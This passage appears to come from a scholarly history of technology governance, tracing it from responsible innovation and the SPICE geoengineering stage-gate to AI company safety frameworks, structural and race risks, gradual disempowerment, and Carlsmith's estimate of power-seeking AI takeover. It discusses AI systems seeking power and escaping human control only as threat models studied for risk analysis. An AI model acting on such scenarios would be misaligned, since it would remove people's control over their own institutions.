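| Can this model break into a company's network? | Technical | Someone chooses the network, the time limit and the tasks worth testing |
| Will it behave in use as it did in tests? | Technical, but unsettled | How much evidence is enough before release |
| What will rivals do if one developer slows down? | Both | The rivals can still choose, and an agreement could change the answer |
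| How likely is a catastrophe? | Both | Any estimate assumes something about future policy |
| Should anyone build the model? | Political | Developers may present it as a matter of what is technically inevitable |

Even the first row is not purely technical. A tester can establish whether a model completes a task, and it would make no sense to put the result to a public vote. But a laboratory that tests for cyberattacks and never for effects on wages has already decided which harms count. The choice of comparison also matters, as much as it did for GM crops. A new model may add little danger compared with what a rival has already released, but a great deal compared with a world where nobody releases such models.

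Identifying experts first requires deciding which fields count, and Collins and Evans admitted having almost nothing to say about this. They could suggest only that a legitimate field should be continuous with accepted science, as sheep farming is with radiation ecology but astrology is not. Much of the dispute over AI catastrophe is about which fields count, since some critics regard the theory that AI could escape human control as speculation with no experts. Experimental research on existing models easily passes the continuity test, but it is harder to tell whether arguments about systems nobody has built do.

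The last row is a bigger problem for AI companies than for their critics. Collins and Evans wanted to limit who takes part in technical decisions, but under their scheme an engineer has no more right than a translator to decide whether a dangerous model should exist. They also deliberately set aside whether scientists are trustworthy. That is a serious omission for AI, because many of the people with the most contributory expertise work for the companies whose products they assess. Outsiders can still compare an institution's past statements with what turned out to be true, as the Cumbrian farmers did with Sellafield.

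## Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation, from nanotechnology to AI, 2002–2026

Governments have to decide when to consult people about a technology, as well as whom to consult. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, this is partly because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and groups form that want it to continue. Risk assessors therefore either have no failure rates to work from or produce their estimates too late to make much difference.

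Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, rather than try to forecast better. He also wanted them to keep several options open and to be wary of systems that consist of a few very large units and need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but seldom use most of these remedies. Advanced AI largely fits the description of the systems he was wary of, since a handful of companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres. Its mistakes are only sometimes easy to correct. A company can, within minutes, withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

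### From nanotechnology to responsible innovation

Early work on nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms, gave social scientists a chance to intervene before the products existed. The US government was spending more than $400 million on it in the 2001 fiscal year and promising sweeping benefits, while the software entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of machines that could copy themselves out of control. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argued in *Real-time technology assessment* that nobody needed to know in advance which of these forecasts was right. Building codes and emergency plans reduce hurricane damage even though meteorologists cannot predict a particular hurricane far ahead. The Federal Reserve changes interest rates slightly and watches what happens. Guston and Sarewitz wanted research policy to work in the same way, through small decisions, close monitoring and frequent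 correction.

Earlier technology assessors had mostly advised governments on how to respond to what scientists had already produced. Guston and Sarewitz proposed that social scientists work alongside engineers from the beginning. The social scientists would study comparable past technologies, map who was researching what, survey changes in public knowledge and values, and draw up scenarios to explore the choices still open. The comparison with hurricanes is weak because people who disagree about what a technology is for will also disagree about which changes count as corrections. Guston and Sarewitz partly acknowledged this when they remarked that Americans agree natural disasters are bad.

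Guston and his colleagues at Arizona State University developed these ideas into anticipatory governance, which combines three activities. Foresight means imagining several plausible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen. Engagement means discussing a technology with the public before its makers have settled its design. Integration means having social scientists work with laboratory researchers and question their choices. Erik Fisher, for example, joined a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado and regularly asked the engineers why they had chosen one material or procedure over another. Such questions can change how a laboratory works, but they rarely change the goals its sponsors fund.

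In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten brought much of this work together in a framework for responsible innovation. Under it, researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, including unintended ones, and be reflexive, or thoughtful about their own assumptions and motives. They should also include people from outside their field and be responsive, changing direction when circumstances or public values require it. In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues insist that such a framework must cover the purposes of innovation as well as its products. The framework was the most direct attempt to make Wynne's upstream questions a regular part of research.

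### The SPICE balloon, 2010–2012

The best-known trial of the framework involved Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a project that British research councils funded after a 2010 workshop on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet by throwing particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. The SPICE team wanted to know whether people could imitate this by pumping particles up a pipe hanging from a balloon some 20 kilometres high. They planned to start by spraying a little water from a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water could not affect the climate, so an ordinary risk assessor would have had little reason to object.

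The research councils nevertheless put a stage-gate in front of the test, a point at which a project must satisfy reviewers before it continues. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten worked alongside the project, and the gate drew on their dimensions, as Fondazione Bassetti (2013) recounts. An independent panel would judge the team's response to a set of criteria, then advise the councils whether the test should proceed and on what conditions. There were five criteria:

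- The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks.
- The test complies with the relevant regulations.
- The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
- The team has described future applications and impacts, and has a way to review them as new information appears.
- The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think of those applications and impacts.

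The panel met in June 2011. It accepted the team's answers on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. That September, shortly before the planned launch, the councils postponed the test so the team could do this work. At almost the same time, more than fifty campaign groups called for the test to be cancelled. The ETC Group, which had named the "Terminator" seeds while operating under an earlier name, led the campaign.

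In May 2012 the project's leader, the Bristol volcanologist Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He was worried that no international agreement governed such experiments. Before anyone proposed the project, people connected with SPICE had applied for a patent on a way of delivering the particles. The team learned the details only a year into the work, and Watson considered the application a potentially serious conflict of interest. Further delay for consultation would in practice have ended the test anyway. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

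The panel delayed a harmless experiment because the team had not thought enough about where it might lead. No estimate of the experiment's danger could have justified that delay. But the panel did not stop the project, and none of its five criteria mentioned patents. Partly by luck, the delay gave the patent time to matter. Nobody can say how much the protest influenced the councils or Watson, and scholars who had helped design the gate published the main account of it. Before the panel met, the councils had already decided that Britain should study geoengineering, so the team had to explain the purpose of the work, but nobody voted on that purpose.

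The councils could enforce the gate because they controlled the money. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. The Mexican government announced a ban only after journalists had reported the release.

### When "if" becomes "then"

People who try to anticipate a technology can end up taking it for granted. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) made this complaint in *If and Then* about ethicists debating how nanotechnology might enhance human beings. He describes a sentence that begins with a mere possibility and ends with a demand for action now. Philosophers can fairly ask whether withholding a treatment would be tantamount to murder if it could extend life indefinitely. But some enthusiasts went on to claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, as though the research were bound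 to succeed.

Nordmann thought this pattern did harm because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to remote futures neglect technologies that are already changing their lives. He recommended asking first about present conditions. When someone says that the Netherlands will flood if global warming continues, people sensibly ask whether it will continue and what they can do about it before they work out the ethics of a submerged country. In the same way, people who hear that an AI race will end in disaster can ask who is racing and whether the racers could stop.

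The objection is weaker as a rule about which dangers deserve attention. An unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for if it is bad enough, and Collingridge's dilemma implies that anyone who waits for solid evidence may act too late. One of Nordmann's examples, the proposal that criminal law should hold machines responsible if they came to act more independently, is also less convincing now. That proposal remains speculative, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks without supervision, so Nordmann's question about present conditions would lead people to that subject.

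### Politics, and a funding line

Another objection is that responsible innovation assumes people will reach agreement if they talk early enough. Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, examined the European Union's version and a Flemish nanotechnology project called NanoSoc, and found little room in either for conflicts over power. Their designers paid attention to who took part and whether the procedure was fair. They largely ignored how participants use arguments strategically, who has the authority to decide between conflicting values, and whether any institution must act on the result. Genus and Stirling make the related point that a researcher who reflects privately on the values behind a project has not answered to anybody for them. SPICE bears this out, since a dispute over who might own the technology did more to end the test than the public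 discussion the panel had asked for.

The European Commission's version of responsible innovation was short-lived and unstable. In *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation*, Griessler, Braun and colleagues (2023) trace its history from 2010, when a reorganisation abolished the Commission's directorate for science and society. One official recalled that the remaining staff came up with the phrase "responsible research and innovation" during a day-long brainstorming meeting about how to make their work more politically relevant. The Commission left the idea out of its first proposal for Horizon 2020, the research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, and the European Parliament restored it.

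In practice the Commission turned responsible research and innovation into five "keys" of gender equality, public engagement, science education, open access and ethics. Most of these are worthwhile, and officials could measure progress on them. But a research team can publish its papers free of charge and recruit more women without discussing why anyone wants the technology. The dedicated programme received €462 million, well under one per cent of Horizon 2020. The next programme, Horizon Europe, has no equivalent, and its legal texts barely mention the concept. Griessler and colleagues, who worked on many of the funded projects, report that supporters within the Commission never agreed on a stable definition, and that by 2015 the new research commissioner preferred the slogan "open science".

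Britain kept the idea closer to its original form. In 2013 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of SPICE's funders, adopted a version that asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Universities have taken it up unevenly. For AI, public funders set up a £31 million programme, Responsible AI UK, in 2023, but government policy soon moved away from this approach. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which a technology entrepreneur wrote for the government, told ministers to "be on the side of innovators". *Responsible AI* (Inglesant, 2025), an article for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, compared the AI boom to a steamroller running over responsible innovation. Inglesant worried less that AI would malfunction than that it would work as intended, with social effects that people had foreseen and ignored.

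### Gates inside AI companies

The leading AI companies have meanwhile built their own gates. A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold in what the industry calls evaluations. If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use similar schemes under other names.

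AI safety researchers call these promises if-then commitments. They are a good answer to Nordmann because they treat a danger as hypothetical until a test shows otherwise. They also answer part of Collingridge's dilemma, because the company commits itself early, while doing so is still easy, and nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive. Responsible innovation is less definite, since its four dimensions do not specify any finding that would oblige a researcher to stop.

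A safety promise becomes harder to keep as the threshold that triggers it approaches. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These clauses may be sensible for a single firm in a competitive market, but they make the commitments weakest in a race, when outsiders most need them.

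The grounds for stopping are narrow. OpenAI applies its thresholds only to harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Translators' gradual loss of clients over five years is unlikely to qualify, however many translators it affects. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but it defines catastrophic risk by deaths or damage from a single incident. A defender could reply that thresholds must be specific to be testable, and that labour ministries are better placed than AI companies to deal with wages. Both points have some merit. But although Anthropic, for example, publishes data on how people use its models at work, no finding in those data triggers a safeguard.

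| | SPICE stage-gate | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review | A planned outdoor test | A new model or a marked gain in capability |
| Who writes the criteria | The public funders, with social scientists | The company |
| Who judges the evidence | An independent panel | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| What can cause a delay | Danger, illegality, or too little thought about future uses and public views | Severe harm that the company has chosen to track |
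| Who may stop the work | The funders or the project's leader | The company's leaders and board |
| Whether purpose comes up | The team must explain it | The framework assumes it |

Outside testers can embarrass a company but cannot block a release. Governments have more power than the table suggests. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. But this power covers only what companies sell in Europe, so the Commission cannot use it to decide whether a company should train a more capable model.

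Biologists set the precedent for this division of labour. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and matched laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Modern biosafety levels descend partly from those rules, and Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that some 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Asilomar was still a considerable success on its own terms, since the scientists kept to their moratorium and their guidelines shaped later regulation. Sundaram, who studies threats to human survival, wants governance to steer science through training, funding and professional norms, as well as decide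 which research may proceed. Her chapter is evidence that people who take catastrophe seriously can also ask what direction science should take. Stilgoe, who describes AI as a case of organised irresponsibility, is more hostile to the research communities forming around AI "safety" and "alignment", and regards them as a problematic way of taking responsibility.

Companies change their purposes, mostly without outside review. Inglesant points out that OpenAI, whose charter promises to benefit all of humanity, softened its ban on military uses in early 2024 and by December had partnered with an arms company to develop defences against drones. The closest thing to a public review of its purpose came in 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California examined its plan to reorganise. They had this power under charity law because OpenAI began as a charity, and they let the plan proceed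 on conditions meant to protect its mission. Their review could cover whether the company was keeping to its stated purpose, but not whether anyone should pursue that purpose.

The dispute over who should judge continues. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that keeping AI safe is an engineering problem that the companies building it are well placed to solve. *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) sets this view against two European Environment Agency reports, which contain more than thirty case histories of people missing, heeding or exaggerating early warnings about technologies. Maynard, a risk scientist, produced the resource with extensive help from an AI model. It applies the anticipatory tradition to frontier AI, as do some of the public panels that governments and companies have convened, but no developer has to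 respond to it.

SPICE's engineers had to answer the panel because the research councils controlled their funding. Private investors control most of the funding for frontier AI, but AI companies still need things from public bodies, such as electricity connections, planning permission and government contracts. A public body could make any of these conditional on answers to the panel's questions about future uses and public views. The European experience suggests that companies would soon learn to write satisfactory answers, unless the officials reading them were prepared to refuse.

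## Structural risk enters AI safety, 2019–2025

The safety gates at AI companies test one model at a time, so they can miss harms that arise because several companies are rushing at once. AI safety researchers described such harms before the gates existed. In 2019 most analysts divided AI dangers into misuse, such as a fraudster making fake videos, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain leading to a harm. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

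Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected partly to the remedies that follow from framing AI risk as misuse or accident. People who worry about misuse want to deter or disarm a malicious person, and people who worry about accidents want a more careful engineer. Both assume that changing one person's behaviour would make a large difference, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations it would make almost none. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They wanted analysts to add a structural perspective, using "structure" as social scientists do, to mean the environment and incentives in which people act.

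Their historical example was the European railway system in 1914. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. But on one well-known account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war.

### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe first asked how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a rival track a state's hidden submarines and missiles, that state might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve AI weapons. They did not claim to know how plausible this was. They saw a similar danger in computer networks, where AI may help attackers more than defenders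 and so give states a reason to break into one another's systems first. Outside security, they mentioned monopoly, the loss of privacy, and labour displacement if AI made it more attractive to replace workers with capital.

They then asked how existing pressures shape AI, using the example of the Uber crash that Stilgoe later treated as a case of organised irresponsibility. By their account, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

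Governments can relieve such pressure at home through regulation and liability law, but no authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would probably build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed". They recommended that AI policy discussions include social scientists and historians, who study how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone wanting them. They also wanted countries to start developing shared rules, and cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree.

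### Two firms and a shorter test

In July 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined how competition might affect AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. The three thought these reasons were weaker for AI, partly because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and partly because some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. If being first to market is valuable, a company that takes longer to test also loses money. Careful development then becomes a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each has a reason not to be.

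In a hypothetical example, firms A and B are building similar AI systems, and the market is worth 100 to whichever releases first. Each can test its system for six months or two. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one chooses two months, it has an 80 per cent chance of being first. A system tested for two months has a 20 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and one tested for six months has none. If there is any accident, each firm loses 100, because customers and regulators turn against the whole industry.

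If A cuts testing and B does not, A expects 80 from the market and loses 20 on average to accidents, which leaves 60. B expects 20 from the market and also loses 20, which leaves nothing. If both cut testing, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36 per cent, so each firm expects 50 − 36 = 14.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
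| **A cuts testing** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 14, B gets 14 |

A does better by cutting testing whatever B does. If B tests fully, A expects 60 instead of 50, and if B cuts testing, A expects 14 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both firms cut testing and expect 14 each, when they could have expected 50 each if both had tested fully.

Suppose A's system causes an accident. Investigators will find a flaw that longer testing would have caught, and they can fairly blame A for missing it. But if A replaces its managers, the new ones will face the same payoffs. A manager who insisted on full testing would reduce the chance of an accident from 36 to 20 per cent, but would expect to earn nothing. If ten firms were cutting testing in this way and one of them stopped, the chance would fall only from 89 to 87 per cent. The avalanche comparison therefore fits a race among many firms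 much better than a race between two.

A regulator could change the result by imposing a fine of 15 on any firm that cuts testing. A firm that cuts would then earn 45 instead of 50 if its rival tests, and −1 instead of 0 if its rival cuts, so both firms would test.

In this example each firm cuts testing even if it is certain its rival will not. With a more dangerous technology, firms can race only because each fears the other will cut testing. If short testing carries a 40 per cent chance of an accident, a firm that cuts alone expects a payoff of 40, which is less than the 50 it would get if both tested fully. But if its rival cuts, it expects −20 from full testing and −14 from cutting. Neither firm now gains by cutting alone, but either will cut if it thinks the other is more than 62.5 per cent likely to.

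Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make cooperation easier, and all five appear in the example. Trust is each firm's estimate of what the other will do. The other four correspond to numbers in the table: a large gain when everyone cooperates (50), a small loss from cooperating alone (0), little to gain from exploiting a careful rival (60), and a large shared loss when nobody cooperates (14). The table leaves out the accident's harm to people outside the firms, which Askell and colleagues thought companies would spend too little on preventing.

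They described their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Being first may not be an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also warned that treating companies as if they care only about profit can lead them to behave that way.

### Models and an experiment

Game theorists had described AI races before anyone called them structural. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams can give up safety to improve their chance of winning, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. In *To regulate or not* (2019), firms advance over many rounds. Those that ignore safety procedures save money and move faster, but each violation adds to their chance of a setback. The paper uses a model because there was not enough data on real AI races.

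Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

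The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and the data did not support those predictions. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han did find that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included. These results fit the idea that people cut corners because of what a rival does, but the researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and the players endangered only themselves.

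### A perspective or a category?

Writers soon used "structural risk" in different ways. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger treated "unsafe development races" as a hazardous social condition that made a catastrophic release of AI more likely, rather than as a catastrophe in itself.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who both worked on AI governance, tried to clarify the term "structural risk" in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post from about 2022. They held that structure is first of all a perspective on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much money should go to structural risk, because any accident or misuse may also have structural causes. It still makes sense to ask how much a particular danger depends on incentives, and whether changing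 those incentives would reduce it more than other measures.

Clarke and Whittlestone did think the perspective brings out two groups of risks. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and some scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include a nuclear war that starts because AI has made missiles easier to find. Clarke later had doubts even about this, and wrote under the post that the main point was just that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three.

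In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) went further and argued for dropping the old division altogether. Krueger thought that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, the danger that it will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, was structural, "like climate change". Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, and calling it misuse suggests a villain. Krueger expected a more ordinary cause, with fairly selfish people accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Without regulation, this is what usually happens when a technology can harm people other than its buyers and sellers.

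Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "structural" implies less blame than "accident". People blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, which were accidents, but "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often more accurate, because people who hear "accident" may conclude that developers only need to take more care. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended a simpler distinction between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does not. Byrnes agreed that this leaves out some cases, such as a war in which each side's AI obeys its generals and humanity dies in the crossfire.

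Kyle Kilian gave the idea its most elaborate classification. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defined structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within a wider social system, including its incentives, imbalances of power and chains of reaction. Kilian revised the paper in May 2025. It sorts these risks into three groups:

- Antecedent structural causes are social conditions that come before the danger from AI. A company may release a poorly tested model because a competitor is close behind, or developers may publish a powerful model because their profession values openness.
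- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that push people towards extreme content, and language models that make it easier for amateurs to plan an attack.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which each reaction provokes the next. China opened civilian research to its army, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China hurried to develop its own.

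The groups overlap. An AI race, for example, belongs in both the first and the last, and Kilian admitted that sorting risks this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Kilian traced all three groups to trust, power and incentives, and proposed to study them with scenarios, computer simulations and a "Structural Risk Index".

### Losing influence without a takeover

Until 2025 most structural accounts treated race dynamics as a cause of some other disaster, such as a war or the release of a dangerous system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) argued that neither is needed for a catastrophe, because people could permanently lose influence over their own societies even if AI improves steadily and no AI tries to seize power.

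Institutions serve people partly because citizens vote and consumers choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues thought it matters more that institutions cannot work without people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideas need living people to spread them, so they can do only limited damage before the communities that hold them collapse.

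If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, these ties weaken. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that does not, and a state that does the same will fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compared the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the effect depends on the institutions a country already has.

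Kulveit and colleagues argued that when governments try to repair the damage markets do, they can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody need be poor, but the state no longer depends on its citizens, who depend on it for their income. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also use their money to influence politics and public opinion. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs, and humanity may die out.

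The claim that competition limits choice has a source in STS itself. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Dafoe in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading STS journal. Dafoe argued that economic and military competition constrains what societies do with technology, even if everyone is free for a while to choose otherwise. His argument limits the constructivist view that technology could have turned out differently.

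Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggested measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also proposed taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They expected limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a limit when it costs them more profit.

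### Google DeepMind's division of labour

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Dafoe, who had moved to the company, was a co-author. Shah, Irpan and colleagues identified four areas of risk. Misuse means that a user deliberately does harm with an AI system. Misalignment means that the system knowingly does harm its developer did not intend, and a mistake means that it does so unknowingly. Structural risks are harms that come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

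Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues added that no human or AI intends these harms, and that their causes build up slowly enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This fits job displacement better than a nuclear crisis, although the sensors that make missiles easier to find also take years to build. The paper's examples include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, work that no longer gives a sense of achievement, more stable dictatorships and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues had described three months earlier.

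The paper then leaves structural risks out of its strategy and concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues had grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and they gave three reasons for the exclusion. Structural risks often need a separate approach for each problem. They are harder for an AI developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions. And people may need "a broader political discussion" to decide what would even count as a solution. The paper also sets mistakes aside, as less likely to cause severe harm and easier to manage with ordinary safety engineering.

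They thought technical work was relevant to structural risks. For instance, governments can write loosely worded rules if engineers can reliably train models to follow them. They also hoped the paper would help companies agree on standards and so avoid a race to cut safety.

Shah and colleagues briefly considered whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence at all. They noted that a world without it would avoid its harms but give up "massive benefits" in health, education and economic growth, and they wanted significant evidence before anyone made that choice. They did not say where the political discussion should take place or who should start it, and neither had Rasmussen's team in its earlier work on reactors.

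## Putting a number on AI catastrophe, 2021–2026

Shah and colleagues wanted significant evidence before anyone decided to do without artificial general intelligence. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the evidence people offer is often a catastrophe probability, the estimated chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field call their own estimate "p(doom)". Some reach it by splitting the disaster into steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. Others survey AI researchers or run tournaments in which forecasters debate before submitting predictions.

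### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy, make plans of their own, and understand what they could do with more power. He gave each step in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

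| Step | Ten points lower | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
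| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith's own figures give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent. The outer columns, which are not his, show the result for someone ten points more hopeful or more worried at every step. The highest result is nearly eight times the lowest, although hardly anyone could say why a step deserves 40 per cent rather than 50. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures himself, he got about 1 and 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell which part of the argument had come to worry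 him more.

Carlsmith made each step conditional on the ones before, which in principle avoids the problem of common-mode failures. But he warned that people struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier steps are true, so their later figures may be too low. Adding steps also tends to push the total down, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A version with only three steps also came to about 5 per cent. It was not an independent check, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent. Multiplying the steps also leaves out disasters that skip a step, for which he would have added a percentage point or two.

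Most of Carlsmith's steps are predictions about how people will behave. His second step concerns incentives. In his example, a maker who can only make flammable tables has an incentive to make them if people will buy them, even though buyers would prefer safer ones. At the fourth step, he expects less responsible developers to use dangerous systems and others to feel pressure to keep up, and the record on climate change makes him pessimistic about international agreement. Race dynamics are among his reasons for not choosing a figure lower than 65 per cent for this step.

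An STS critic could fairly object that Carlsmith's estimate replaces the question of whether anyone should build such systems with a guess about whether somebody will. But the steps also show roughly what a political decision could achieve. A treaty that halved the probability at the fourth step would also halve the total, to about 2.6 per cent. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", but he published them because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" communicates less and is harder to argue with.

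### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15 per cent of those invited, 2,778 people, took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The team gave different groups different versions of the question about extinction to test the effect of wording.

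| Estimate the probability of… | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate from the group asked about loss of control was twice that of the group asked about AI advances in general, perhaps because the question about control described a scenario people could imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

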